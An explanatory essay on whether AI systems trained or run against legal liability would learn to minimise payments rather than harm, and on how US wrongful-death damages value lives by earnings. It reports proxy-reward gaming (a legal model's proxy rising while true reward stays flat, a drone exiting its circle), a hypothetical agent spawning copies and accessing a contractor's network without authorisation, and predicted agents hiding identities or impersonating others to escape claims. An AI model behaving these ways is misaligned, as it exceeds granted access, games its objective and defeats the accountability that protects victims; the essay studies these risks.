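# Legal liability as a proxy for harm in AI training, and the unequal pricing of lives

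## What is legal liability, and why is it not the same as harm?

Legal liability is a duty, enforceable in court, to answer for a harm, usually by paying the person who suffered it or their family. Harm is the injury itself, such as a death, a broken leg or a flooded house. The two tend to go together because courts order payment for injuries, but many injuries never lead to a payment, and similar injuries can cost an injurer very different sums. This gap matters for artificial intelligence because developers have to train AI systems on quantities they can measure, and they also have to worry about lawsuits. A system could therefore learn to avoid liability as a proxy for avoiding harm. Casey (2017), in *Amoral Machines*, forecast that profit-seeking firms would build robots that "minimize liability". Such robots would protect people only to the extent that harming them leads to payments.

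### Tort, negligence and strict liability

The relevant branch of law is tort. A tort is a civil wrong, such as a careless injury, for which the victim or the victim's family can sue for money. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) gives the example of a driver who causes a fatal collision while looking at a phone. When the victim has died, relatives or the estate can bring a wrongful death claim. In the United States, tort is mostly state law. Judges developed it case by case, and legislatures have since amended it.

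Most accident cases are about negligence, which means a failure to take reasonable care. The plaintiff, the person suing, has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that the law recognizes that kind of injury. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the harm however careful he was. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) describes negligence as the dominant rule, with strict liability applying mainly to especially dangerous activities such as the use of explosives. American courts also hold sellers strictly liable for injuries from defective products.

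Damages are the money a court orders a defendant to pay. Economic damages cover losses with a price, such as medical bills and lost wages, while noneconomic damages cover pain and grief. In exceptional cases, courts add punitive damages to punish and deter. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges whose "Restatements" summarize American law, began a new Restatement on tort remedies in 2019 and approved it in May 2026. It covers all three kinds of damages.

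Damages mainly aim to compensate the victim's side and to deter future injurers by making carelessness expensive. A defendant who carelessly destroys $3,000 worth of someone's property owes $3,000. If the property is replaceable, that sum serves both aims, because the owner can buy another and the defendant bears the full cost. When someone dies, one sum can't serve both aims in this way, because no payment can restore anything to the person who died. Shavell gives deterrence the most weight. He argues that insurance can compensate victims far more cheaply than courts can, because lawsuits consume a dollar or more in legal and other costs for every dollar that reaches a victim.

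Deterrence has a simple mathematical form. Suppose an injurer spends *x* on care, and an accident that does harm *h* then happens with probability *p(x)*, which falls as *x* rises. Society's expected cost is *x + p(x)h*, and the best level of care minimizes this sum. An injurer under strict liability who pays exactly *h* after every accident has the same expected cost. In this idealized model, a selfish injurer who considers only their own payments therefore chooses the same level of care as a conscientious one.

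The negligence rule produces the same care if courts set the standard correctly, because anyone who meets the standard pays nothing. But some accidents happen even when everyone is careful, and the victim bears the loss. Shavell points out that a careful injurer therefore has too little reason to cut back on the activity itself. A motorist who always drives with due care owes nothing to the people she still hits, so liability gives her no reason to drive fewer miles.

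### The Hand formula

The best-known answer to the question of how much care is reasonable comes from a dispute over a barge. In January 1944, a tug's crew was moving barges in New York harbor when a row of them broke adrift. One, the *Anna C*, came to rest against a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in it, and it sank with its cargo of flour. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard the barge to notice the leak. Its attendant had left 21 hours earlier. The barge's owner claimed for the loss, and the court had to decide whether the attendant's absence counted as a fault on the owner's part.

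Judge Learned Hand (Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*) answered that a barge owner's duty depends on three variables: the probability *P* that the barge will break away, the gravity *L* of the injury if she does, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. An owner who leaves out a precaution is at fault if

*B < P × L*.

Leaving out a precaution that costs 7 and would remove an expected harm of 10 is negligent, but it would not be if the precaution cost 12. Hand concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, given the crowded wartime harbor and the short January days.

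It is disputed whether judges actually reason this way. Porat (2011), in *Misalignments in Tort Law*, cites studies finding that American courts seldom apply the formula explicitly and that most states' standard jury instructions omit it, but he thinks the underlying comparison is still common. The current Restatement, as excerpted in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*, lists the same factors without the formula: the likelihood of harm, its severity, and the burden of precautions.

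Hand had in mind a drifting barge as a "menace to those about her", so *L* is the loss that other people would suffer, not the sum that the owner would later have to pay them. The formula does not specify how to value that loss. Geistfeld (2011), in *The Principle of Misalignment*, stresses that the law can value a life more highly when it defines the duty of care than when it sets the damages, and writes that a self-interested injurer looks at the damages.

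Porat gives the example of a driver who passes through a rich neighborhood and a poor one at the same speed. Courts require the same care in both, and Porat could not find a single decision holding that drivers owe poor neighborhoods less. But damages include lost earnings, so hitting a resident of the rich neighborhood costs the driver more. This difference in damages alone leads him to take less care in the poor neighborhood. Suppose courts demand precautions worth up to 10 everywhere, and expected damages are 15 in the rich neighborhood and 5 in the poor one. In the rich neighborhood, the driver spends the 10 and escapes liability. In the poor one, he spends no more than 5, since he would expect to pay only 5 in damages if he took no precautions.

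Geistfeld answers that negligence law does not allow people to be careless as long as they pay damages. Someone who coolly decides to injure people and pay for it can face punitive damages, or even prosecution for criminal negligence. That is a fair account of what the law demands, but these sanctions are a limited check on behavior. Most states reserve punitive damages for serious misconduct with a bad state of mind, and Porat replies that courts do not routinely impose either sanction in the cases he describes. Coleman, in *Mistakes, Misunderstandings, and Misalignments*, rejects Porat's whole framing and holds that none of his examples is a problem once one understands tort on its own terms. Their dispute is largely about what tort law is for. It does not affect the narrower point on which Porat and Geistfeld agree, that an actor who cares only about compensatory payments will use a different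 number for *L*.

### Where payment departs from harm

That number is smaller than the harm for several reasons. The first is that victims usually don't sue when a lawsuit would cost more than they lost. Shavell imagines a harm that is certain to happen unless the injurer spends one hundredth of the harm's value on care. If the harm is too small to be worth a lawsuit, the injurer has no financial reason to spend even that.

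Other victims sue but cannot prove fault. A driver may cause a crash by not checking the rear-view mirror often enough, but a court cannot easily tell how often a driver looks (Shavell 2005). Others cannot prove causation. A plaintiff ordinarily has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. Suppose pollution raises the number of cancers in a town from 100 to 130. The chance that pollution caused any one patient's cancer is 30 in 130, or about 23 percent, so on that evidence all 130 patients lose, even though the pollution made 30 people ill.

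A defense may also reduce or eliminate the payment. Under a strict rule of contributory negligence, a pedestrian who stepped into the road without looking recovers nothing from the careless driver who hit him, even though his broken leg is as serious as it would be if he had looked. The owner of the *Anna C* could recover only two thirds of the loss from the sinking because the attendant was absent.

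The award may also be smaller than the loss, most clearly when someone dies. Geistfeld notes that in most American states, a wrongful death claim compensates the survivors for their own losses but not for the years of life the dead person lost. He cites jury verdicts in New York City between 1984 and 1993, which averaged over $1 million for a death, over $3 million for brain damage and over $500,000 for a herniated disc, though few people would consider a herniated disc half as bad as dying. Some states also cap the damages a plaintiff can recover, and a defendant with few assets may be unable to pay the full award. In her survey *Tort Damages*, Arlen (1998) concluded that the American rules may well be efficient for replaceable property but generally are not for death and physical injury.

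A less familiar gap between liability and harm arises when a precaution harms someone else. Perry (2024) gives the case of a news site that holds back unconfirmed details about an alleged swindler. This lowers the site's risk of defaming an innocent person but raises the risk that an active swindler will find new victims. He finds that courts have been very unwilling to count the second risk.

Payments can also exceed harm. Punitive damages do so by design, and an injurer who fears that a court will misjudge his conduct may take more care than the harm warrants. For deaths and serious injuries, though, most of the gaps described above make payments too low.

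An injurer's incentive to take precautions depends on expected liability, which is the chance that a harm leads to payment times the size of the payment. Suppose a precaution costs $40,000 and removes a 1 percent chance of a death, a loss that society values at $10 million. Then *P × L* is $100,000, and the precaution is well worth taking. But if the family has only an even chance of suing and winning, and the award would be $2 million, the expected liability for the death is $1 million. Removing a 1 percent chance of that liability saves the injurer only $10,000, which is less than the precaution costs, so he doesn't take it.

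He would still have taken a precaution that cost $5,000. When a liability system underpays for harm, people skip the more expensive precautions but still take the cheap ones. Many ordinary precautions are cheap, so such a system can still prevent many accidents.

Multiplying all damages by the same number would correct the shortfall in payments if it were proportionally equal for everyone, but not if it is large for some victims and small for others. Shavell shows that when only a fraction *q* of injurers pay, multiplying damages by 1/*q* makes expected liability equal the harm. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that this should be the main purpose of punitive damages. A uniform shortfall would also leave the ranking of harms unchanged.

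### Liability as a proxy objective

A training procedure repeatedly scores what an AI system does and adjusts the system to improve the score. The quantity that the procedure raises or lowers is the training objective, and in reinforcement learning the score for a particular output or action is the reward. Designers can rarely measure what they care about directly, such as whether an answer is truthful or a journey is safe, so they train on a measurable substitute, such as ratings from human judges. This substitute is called a proxy objective. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls a reward misspecified when it fails to preserve the order in which the true objective would rank outcomes. Expected liability is misspecified in this sense if it ranks one person's death as worse than another's when the designers regard the two as equal.

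A proxy can track the real goal well on average and still fail when a system is heavily optimized for it. While a system is mediocre, most changes that raise its score also make it better, because there are many ordinary improvements to find. Once those run out, what remains are unusual outputs that score well for the wrong reasons, which the training procedure cannot distinguish from real improvements. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), named after the maxim that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target, analyzes this mathematically. The result depends on how often extreme values occur in the true goal and in the error that separates the proxy from it. Selecting hard for the proxy keeps finding good outcomes if extreme errors are rare enough. If they are more common, it mostly finds large errors, and further optimization becomes useless and then harmful.

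Training a model on a proxy can raise the proxy without improving what it stands for. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a legal-reasoning model on a proxy reward tied to surface features of its answers and separately tracked a true reward. Over about 15,000 scored answers, the proxy rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed close to zero. This proxy was poor from the start, so we can't infer much from it about how quickly a good one decays. The failure also does not require any bad intention in the system. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), reviewing earlier work, describes the gap between a proxy and its target as a property of the proxy, and one that widens as optimization gets stronger.

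Liability's errors as a measure of harm are systematic, because they depend on who the victim is. Suppose a company is choosing routes for its delivery vans in Porat's two neighborhoods. Slowing down everywhere reduces both injuries and payments, and while such measures are available, liability is a decent guide. Moving a trip from the rich neighborhood to the poor one cuts the expected payment from 15 to 5 but prevents no injuries. If the poor neighborhood's streets were twice as dangerous, the move would double the number of people hit and still cut the expected payment from 15 to 10.

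This kind of difference is a valuation distortion, which is a gap between the relative price that liability puts on two harms and their relative size under a stated measure of harm. The measure has to be stated because people disagree about which one is right. Paying more for a banker's death than for a cleaner's is a large distortion if every death counts equally, but not if the harm of a death is measured by the income it destroys. Under any stated measure, we can compare payments with harm for each group to see whose lives count for less when liability stands in for harm.

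## How could an AI system come to minimize liability?

Liability could enter an AI system's objective in four ways. Exposure to lawsuits could shape what a developer trains the system to do. Engineers could write expected legal costs into the rule the system uses to choose actions. The system could learn what to value from court decisions. Or it could take legal consequences into account while working as an agent, planning and carrying out tasks on its own.

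### The developer's own exposure

AI systems have no money of their own, so when one injures somebody, a company usually faces the claim. Casey therefore starts his argument with the company. He borrows an idea from the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who suggested in 1897 that anyone who wants to know what the law is should look at it as a "bad man" would. The bad man ignores ethical rules but wants to avoid paying money or going to jail. Casey expects profit-seeking firms to design robots from this point of view.

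His main example is a traffic accident. Five teenagers chase a ball into the street from behind parked cars, and an approaching self-driving car can't stop in time. It can hit the teenagers, or it can swerve so sharply that it overturns with its one passenger inside. Either way, someone is likely to be seriously injured or die.

Suppose first that the firm behind the car is strictly liable for any harm the car does. Paying one victim costs less than paying five, so a profit-maximizing firm designs the car to swerve. Now suppose the law allows a defense of contributory negligence. The teenagers ran into the road carelessly, so the firm would owe them nothing, but it would still have to pay the passenger. The same firm now designs the car to hit the teenagers, even though the people and the danger are the same as before.

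Casey assumes that each victim's claim costs about the same. If the awards differ, their size can also reverse the outcome. The table below uses invented awards of $1 million per person, except in the last row, where the passenger's award is $6 million.

| Legal rule | Firm pays if the car hits the teenagers | Firm pays if the car swerves | Cheaper for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $5 million | $1 million | Swerve |
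| Contributory negligence defense | $0 | $1 million | Hit the teenagers |
| Strict liability, larger award for the passenger | $5 million | $6 million | Hit the teenagers |

Casey admits this is a simplification. Insurance, legal fees, bad publicity and uncertainty about court rulings all affect a firm's costs. He thinks these complications would make a robot's behavior more nuanced but no more ethical. That conclusion seems hasty for publicity, because a firm that fears public anger has a reason to spare the teenagers even when it owes them nothing. In October 2016, a Mercedes-Benz executive implied that the company's future self-driving cars would save their passengers even if that meant killing pedestrians. After an outcry, the company claimed within days that the executive had been misquoted and that it wanted the highest possible safety for all road users.

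Lemley and Casey (2019) give such pressures more weight in *Remedies for Robots*. If a manufacturer made clear that its car would kill the driver to save a pedestrian, people might not buy the car, and the lost sales could outweigh any saving in liability. A firm cares about its total profits, so how much liability influences a design will depend on how large it is compared with the firm's other costs.

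Casey's essay is a forecast and contains little evidence about what engineers do. His real-world example is Tesla's Autopilot, which keeps the car's speed close to the posted limit. Tesla could have chosen other speeds, each with a different level of risk for passengers and everyone else. Casey sees its choice as "profit prevailing over ethics". But a company that wanted its cars to obey the law would have made the same choice, so the example doesn't show which motive Tesla had.

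Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, argues that developers should use law to guide AI systems, but he thinks Casey goes too far. He argues that a developer can't avoid giving a system some ethical outlook just by focusing on liability, because legal reasoning draws on values from outside the law, and the law often permits several courses of action without specifying which is best. This is a good reason to think that minimizing liability would be a poor substitute for ethics, but it is a weaker reply to Casey's prediction, since a firm can follow a financial incentive even if it isn't a complete guide to conduct.

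For a chatbot, the incentive could work through ordinary training. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes how people or other AI systems score a model's outputs during training against a text in which its developers set out how it should behave. If that text reflects the company's legal worries, training will steer the model away from answers that could get the company sued. The model would need no information about lawsuits to learn to avoid those answers, and neither users nor the model could easily tell whether the original reason was to prevent harm or to limit liability.

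### Legal costs in a decision rule

A more direct way is to put liability into the calculation a robot makes before it acts. Casey quotes the robotics scholar Noah Goodall on how advanced robots reportedly handle unclear cases. The robot multiplies the benefit or cost of each possible outcome by its likelihood, adds up the results, and acts if the benefits exceed the costs by enough. This resembles the Hand formula, but Casey expects profit-maximizing firms to count only the costs they will bear themselves.

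Lemley and Casey use a red light to explain two ways of representing a law in such a system. On one view, the red light is a prohibition. Nobody may drive through it, and the fine exists because the police can't physically stop everyone who tries. On the other view, the fine is part of the price of driving through, and drivers may do so if they are willing to risk the fine and the cost of an accident.

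People can hold a mixture of both views, but a programmer has to choose. She can write an if-then rule that keeps the car out of the intersection while the light is red, or she can give entering on red a negative weight, which the car compares with what it would gain. An infinite weight has the same effect as the rule. With any finite weight, the car will run the light when the gain is big enough.

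Suppose running a red light carries a 2 percent chance of a $300 fine and a one in 100,000 chance of a crash that would cost $1 million in damages. The expected cost is $6 for the fine plus $10 for the crash, or $16. If running the light saves time worth $12, the car stops. At an otherwise identical intersection where the likely victims would receive half as much in damages, the expected cost is $11, so the car runs the light, whereas a car with the if-then rule "if the light is red, stop" would stop at both.

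Lemley and Casey expect most applications to use prices rather than absolute rules, because absolute rules cause problems in practice. People understand that "don't run a red light" has an unspoken exception for emergencies, such as a truck that is about to hit the car from the side. A programmer can include an exception only if she thinks of it and can specify it exactly. Rules may also conflict with each other, and when a system has learned its own way of making decisions, engineers can't easily predict how a fixed rule will interact with what it has learned. Weighing risks against goals avoids many of these problems.

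They acknowledge that people often respond to law differently. In *French v. Dwiggins*, a 1984 Ohio case about a fatal motorcycle accident, a new statute had expanded what families could recover for a wrongful death. The court thought the defendant could not reasonably be expected to have behaved differently because of the change. That is plausible for a human driver, but a car that used expected damages as a weight would behave differently as soon as someone updated the number.

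Their argument against absolute rules is convincing, but it doesn't show that the weights have to equal the firm's legal bill. A designer could attach the same large weight to every death, whatever a court would award. The car could still run a red light to escape the truck, but it would have no reason to take more risks with people whose families would receive less in damages.

Lemley and Casey also list several obstacles to writing accurate legal costs into a machine:

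- Many systems pursue goals that have nothing to do with money. A surgical robot might maximize successful operations, for example, so someone would first have to convert legal costs and medical success into a common unit.
- The designer would have to predict what juries will award, although different juries disagree about how much money a given injury is worth.
- Several companies may have built, trained and operated the system, and a firm that expects another firm to pay will leave the cost out.
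- Programmers may see no reason to consider the law, or may do it badly.

Another obstacle is that a company might face larger awards if a plaintiff's lawyer found a dollar figure for each type of victim in its code. Jurors have reacted with horror to internal company memos that seemed to weigh lives against business considerations. This risk gives companies a reason to keep explicit liability figures out of their software. It is less of a deterrent to the indirect influence through training described above, which leaves no such figure to find.

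Training can also produce unplanned responses to a penalty. Lemley and Casey describe engineers who trained a drone to stay inside a circle and fly toward its center. Whenever the drone left the circle, they switched it off and carried it back in. The drone learned that when it was far from the center, flying out of the circle was the quickest way back. Similarly, designers might penalize a system for legal claims so that it avoids injuring anyone, and the system could instead learn to avoid the people who bring claims.

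### Obeying the law and minimizing payments

A system that treats law as a prohibition and one that treats it as a price can behave alike most of the time, because the expected penalty for breaking the law is often large. When the penalty is small, they can behave differently. This difference matters for judging legal alignment, a research program that could be mistaken for a plan to make AI systems minimize liability.

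Kolt and colleagues define legal alignment as designing AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. Under this approach, systems would follow the rules that would bind a human in the same position, even where those rules don't formally apply to AI. Systems would also use judges' methods for interpreting vague texts, so that they could apply an instruction such as "respect privacy" more predictably. The duties that come with legal relationships, such as those of an employee or a trustee, would serve as models for how an AI assistant should treat its user.

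Kolt and colleagues write that legal alignment is "not primarily concerned with allocating liability", which they leave to ordinary regulation and tort law. They also regard legal alignment as a lower bound, since much harmful behavior is legal. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act similarly refers to AI conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it. This test depends on what the system did, regardless of how much money a victim could recover.

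One of their examples is an AI agent that builds a website. A legally aligned agent checks each picture's license and doesn't copy protected pictures without permission. An agent that minimized payments would estimate how likely each photographer is to notice and sue, then pay the well-funded agencies and copy from amateurs who can't afford a lawyer. Porat's driver minimizes payments in the same way by taking less care in the poor neighborhood.

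A distinction from legal theory that Boeglin mentions helps to explain the difference. Conduct rules guide how the public behaves, while decision rules guide the officials who apply the law. The duty to drive carefully is a conduct rule. The method for calculating a dead person's lost earnings fits better among the decision rules, because courts use it to decide how much to award after the harm has happened. A system that uses this method to decide whom to protect is treating a decision rule as a conduct rule.

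An effort to make AI systems obey the law can turn into an effort to minimize penalties. Boeglin accepts that nobody can comply perfectly with the hundreds of thousands of American laws and regulatory provisions, and suggests that AI systems could concentrate on laws that "carry meaningful sanctions and are regularly enforced". This is sensible for obsolete or trivial rules. But if the authorities enforce a law less often on behalf of some victims, a system that followed the advice mechanically would also give less weight to those victims' rights.

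The same problem arises in a procedure that Cullen O'Keefe, a researcher on AI and law, sketched in 2022 and that Boeglin reproduces. The system refuses to do anything clearly illegal. If an action might be illegal, the system gives all the relevant facts to a legal counselor, either a human or another AI system, and asks what legal consequences to expect. It then weighs these consequences against the benefit to its user. If "consequences" means expected payments, an action that might be illegal will look more acceptable when the person it might injure is unlikely to sue. Many everyday risks could fall into this uncertain category, because negligence cases often depend on what was reasonable.

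### Learning values from court decisions

Courts produce a huge record of judgments about human behavior, and some researchers want to use it to train AI systems. In *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, Nay (2023) examined whether language models could recognize breaches of fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act in another person's interest, such as a financial adviser's duty to a client. He also proposed using court opinions as a source of rewards for training.

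Nay began with more than 18,000 American court opinions from 2018 to 2022 that mentioned a breach of fiduciary duty, and kept the 1,000 that discussed the subject most extensively. A language model then broke each opinion into steps. Each step described a situation, an action, and a "legal reward", which recorded the court's view of the action as positive, negative or unsure. After Nay removed the less useful results, just over 500 opinions remained, with a median of seven steps each.

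In one example, a bank that ran a retirement plan for its employees kept the plan in expensive mutual funds even though cheaper versions with identical management services were available. This action was labeled "negative". Nay then showed several models other actions without their labels and had the models predict them. Always giving the same answer would have been right about half the time. A small OpenAI model from 2020 was right 27 percent of the time, while two later ones were right 73 and 78 percent of the time.

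These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current ones can do. The model with the best score had also written the labels, which weakens the test. Nay described the results as provisional and planned to have paralegals check the data. Some steps in the bank example are the plaintiffs' allegations, which may differ from what happened.

Nay proposed rewarding an AI system according to labels that record whether a court approved of an action, but did not carry out this training. The labels contain no sums of money, so a breach that cost its victims $1,000 and one that cost them $1 billion would both count as negative. Training on these labels would therefore teach a system to obey a legal standard rather than to reduce payments.

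A small change would turn his method into training on liability. A developer could replace "negative" with the amount the court ordered the defendant to pay, perhaps because a number contains more information than a label. The system would then learn that careless conduct is worse when it kills a high earner. It would also learn nothing from the many injuries that never reach a court.

Boeglin raises another possibility, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system observes behavior and infers the goal behind it. He points out that a system won't learn what is ethical by watching ordinary people, because they often behave badly, but it might learn what is legal by watching judges decide which conduct is lawful. If a developer applied the method to damages instead, the system could conclude that society considers some deaths much worse than others, when the court was only calculating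 what the survivors had lost.

A system that has learned from damages that one person matters less than another would be harder to correct than one that merely avoids payments, because it would treat the two people differently even when neither could sue, including in situations where the law plays no role. A system that merely avoids payments would have no reason to do so.

Kolt and colleagues note that the text used for language models' initial training includes extensive collections of case law. But at that stage a model learns to predict text, including arguments against a rule as well as the rule itself. Its familiarity with how courts calculate damages is therefore not evidence that it values people accordingly.

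### Agents that respond to legal consequences

In the cases so far, liability influences a system before anyone uses it, but an agent could also respond to liability while it works. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) want the law to use this possibility. They imagine someone who asks an AI assistant to speed up a slow home internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself and consults models from other companies. Months later, federal agents arrive because the home network has been using a defense contractor's network without authorization. Nobody can work out which system was responsible.

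Arbel and colleagues think that making the owners of AI agents pay is only part of the answer. An owner can't check every decision an agent makes, or there would be little point in having one. They compare this to a murder committed by a store employee. The law may hold the store responsible if it was careless in choosing or supervising the employee, but it also has to punish the employee, who knew what he was planning and could most easily have prevented it. They argue that a competent AI agent will refrain from a harmful act if the legal sanction would set back its goals more than the act would advance them. The argument doesn't require the agent to be conscious.

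Lemley and Casey are more doubtful, because a robot that isn't programmed to care about money "won't be deterred by any level of legal sanction". Arbel and colleagues answer that an agent needs resources for almost any goal, especially computing power, which it needs to run at all. They propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which humans would own and AI agents would manage. It would hold the money and computing power that the agents use, and people could sue it. If it injured someone, it would risk losing those resources, so the agents would take precautions even if they didn't care about the law.

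They also expect badly governed A-corps to waste their resources, run out of computing power and disappear. If damages were a large enough expense, this selection would also favor A-corps that paid less in damages, even if nobody had designed them to minimize liability.

This mechanism would expose AI systems more directly than any other in this section to the prices that courts set. An A-corp that expected to pay $5 million for one death and $500,000 for another would have ten times the financial incentive to prevent the first. It could also reduce its payments without preventing any harm. Arbel and colleagues predict that AI agents whose actions may incur liability will try to hide who was involved, for instance by creating more entities or impersonating others. They propose a digital certificate that ties each of an A-corp's official actions to its human owners. This would make it harder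 for an A-corp to escape claims without making the claims more equal.

A-corps are still a proposal, and the argument for them is theoretical. It explains how a capable agent with resources to lose could respond to damages, but it doesn't show that current agents do.

### What developers say

In public documents, developers mostly tell models to obey the law or avoid harm. Kolt and colleagues report that model specifications, which describe how developers want their systems to behave, require compliance with applicable laws. Anthropic's original "constitution" for its Claude models included principles based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and on Apple's terms of service, though the revised version does not. Meta's filter Llama Guard sorts dangerous content into categories that come partly from law, such as violent crime, defamation and intellectual property. OpenAI's Model Spec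 ranks its rules in a "chain of command", but Kolt and colleagues note that it can still be hard to tell which rule or value should come first.

Developers nevertheless have financial reasons to care about liability. Some have promised to defend their customers against certain third-party claims over what their AI systems do, so they could have to pay if a model's output breaks the law. Boeglin thinks most developers want both to align their systems and to avoid liability, and he presents it as an advantage of legal alignment that one effort would serve both purposes. Because of this overlap, a developer's statement that its model follows the law doesn't show which purpose decides a close case.

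There is no public evidence that any developer trains a model directly on damages awards, but public documents could not rule it out, because developers disclose little about what legal data they use or how they use it. Many leading reward models, which score a system's outputs during training, are not public either. Kolt and colleagues want outside researchers to have access to the specifications and standing instructions that companies use in their products, with trade secrets removed if necessary. This would make it easier to check whether a developer's legal worries have shaped what its models do.

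## How do courts price a death, and why do earnings matter so much?

An AI system that measured harm by payments would depend on the sums courts award. American courts add up what particular people lost when someone died, rather than starting with a price for a life. If the victim was of working age, the largest loss is usually income.

### Who can claim, and for what

Every American state has a wrongful death statute, which creates and restricts the claim. Each statute defines who counts as a survivor, and a narrow definition can exclude many people (Owens, 2024, *Putting a Price on Your Child*). In 2001, most states gave unmarried partners no right to claim, according to the *Final Report of the Special Master* (Feinberg, Biros and colleagues, 2004) on the federal fund for victims of the September 11 attacks.

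Survivors can generally recover their financial losses, but some states restrict payment for grief or lost companionship. Missouri's statute, for example, lets a family recover for the loss of a relative's companionship, comfort and guidance, but not for grief.

RealClearHistory's *Price of Life Is Too Low* gives the example of a 40-year-old doctor killed by a texting driver. Her husband and children could seek money for any pain she felt before she died, her medical treatment, her funeral and the income she would have brought home. The lost income is often the largest part.

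The doctor herself suffered the pain and incurred the medical bills before she died, so the claim for those losses passes to her estate, the property and legal rights she leaves behind. If she died instantly, there is little or nothing to claim for pain. Arlen cites a study of cases with awards for suffering before death, in which the average award was $83,700 and the median was $28,500, in 1987 dollars.

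Most states measure lost income by how much of it would have reached the survivors. Others measure the loss to the estate, which is roughly what the victim would have earned over a lifetime, minus their own living costs. The choice matters most for people who supported nobody. If a single woman earned $80,000 a year and gave none of it to relatives, her parents have lost little or no money. A claim based on survivors' losses may therefore be small, while one based on the loss to her estate could exceed $1 million.

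### From a salary to an award

A jury normally decides the sum after hearing from economists hired by each side. An economist starts with the victim's annual earnings, including benefits such as pension contributions, and estimates how many more years the victim would have worked. This estimate, called work-life expectancy, usually comes from a statistical table.

The economist then subtracts what the victim would have spent on themselves, such as food, clothes and travel, because the family would never have received that money. The economist doesn't make this deduction for someone who survives an injury but can't work, because that person still has those expenses. This is one reason killing a person can cost an injurer less than disabling them.

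Courts also count household services, such as cooking, repairs and child care. They usually value this work at what it would cost to hire someone else to do it.

Finally, the economist discounts the future losses. A family that receives all the money now can invest it, so it needs less than the total lost income. But the victim's pay would probably have risen, which increases the loss. A net discount rate combines the two effects. If safe investments earn 5 percent a year and wages grow by 3 percent, the net rate is about 2 percent.

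Experts can disagree at every step. In *Childs v. United States*, a 1996 federal case in Georgia that Owens describes, the defense's experts valued the deaths at up to $1.5 million less than the families' experts did, only because the two sides used different methods and statistics.

### Three deaths compared

Suppose a 40-year-old woman earns $80,000 a year, has 25 working years left and spends 30 percent of her income on herself. Her death costs her family $56,000 a year, or $1.4 million in total before discounting. The present value of losing *A* dollars a year for *n* years, at a net discount rate of *r*, is

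*A × (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ) / r*.

At 2 percent over 25 years, this formula multiplies the annual loss by about 19.5, which gives about $1.09 million.

Suppose the same woman was out of work when she died, and the court imputes earnings of $20,000 a year to her, meaning it assumes she could have earned that much. If nothing else changes, her family loses $14,000 a year, which is worth about $273,000. A third victim was retired and had no earnings, but she did household work worth $5,000 a year to her family and would have continued for another eight years. That loss is worth about $37,000.

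The last column adds $250,000 for noneconomic loss to each award. The figures don't account for taxes or for any household work by the first two victims.

| Victim | Family's annual loss | Years | Economic damages | With $250,000 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employed, earning $80,000 | $56,000 | 25 | $1,093,000 | $1,343,000 |
| Out of work, imputed $20,000 | $14,000 | 25 | $273,000 | $523,000 |
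| Retired, household services only | $5,000 | 8 | $37,000 | $287,000 |

If courts count only economic damages, the injurer pays 4 times as much for the employed woman's death as if she had been out of work, and about 30 times as much as for the retired person's death. Adding $250,000 to each award reduces these ratios to about 2.6 and 4.7.

The example probably understates the gap between the first two victims, because it assumes that both spend 30 percent of their income on themselves, and poorer people generally need a larger share to live on. Feinberg and colleagues note that low earners often consume more than 100 percent of their own income, because other people or public programs meet some of their needs. A strict consumption deduction would then eliminate the claim for lost earnings. The family of the woman who was out of work would receive only the $250,000, and the ratio would rise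 from 2.6 to 5.4.

### Caps and punitive damages

Since an equal noneconomic award narrows these gaps, a cap on such awards can widen them. California's original 1975 cap for medical malpractice cases was $250,000 (Engstrom and Rabin, 2019, *California Bars the Calculation of Tort Damages Based on Race, Gender and Ethnicity*). Suppose a jury awards $1 million in noneconomic damages for each of the three deaths. Total damages for the employed woman's death would be about twice those for the retired person's without the cap, and 4.7 times as large with it.

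The cap applies to everyone, but it removes most of the retired person's award and only about a third of the employed woman's. It does not reduce her economic damages, however high her salary was.

If a jury sets punitive damages at twice the compensatory damages, the ratio between two victims' awards stays the same, but if it chooses a fixed sum based on how badly the defendant behaved, the ratio shrinks. This seldom matters in ordinary negligence cases, where punitive damages are rarely available.

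### Victims with little or no salary

Courts usually ask what the victim could have earned, known as earning capacity, so they don't always assume that an unemployed person would never have earned anything. Recent income may be a poor guide to earning capacity. LSU Law Center gives the example of a doctor who is badly injured six months after starting a private practice. His lawyer has to present projections, because his income so far is little indication of what he would have made once the practice was established.

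Owens explains that when a victim's current earnings are missing, an expert may use average wages for people with the same education. Courts generally accept such averages unless there is evidence that the victim would have earned more or less. A court may therefore value the death of a recently laid-off engineer much like that of an employed one. For someone who left school early and hadn't worked for ten years, the starting average is lower, and the defense can use the victim's work history to argue for an even lower figure.

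For people who care for children or relatives without pay, damages depend on the household services calculation. Suppose a full-time carer does work that would cost her family $30,000 a year to replace, and she would have continued for 15 years. At a 2 percent net discount rate, the loss is about $385,000. That is substantial, but it is based on the wages of the people who would replace her, and their jobs are low-paid.

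When a carer who also has a job dies, the claim for lost earnings can be smaller if caring has lowered her pay. Cahill, Spizman and Carson (2021), in *A Closer Look at Race, Ethnicity, and Gender Neutral Models*, cite research finding that mothers' earnings can be as much as 40 percent lower, relative to men's, five to ten years after a first child. A claim for household services can make up some of the difference, but only if the family asks for it and can show what work she did at home.

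Work-life tables reinforce the problem because they count only paid work. According to a 2014 paper cited in a letter from civil rights groups to forensic economists (National Consumer Law Center, 2019), men and women had nearly the same number of working years over a lifetime when unpaid work was included.

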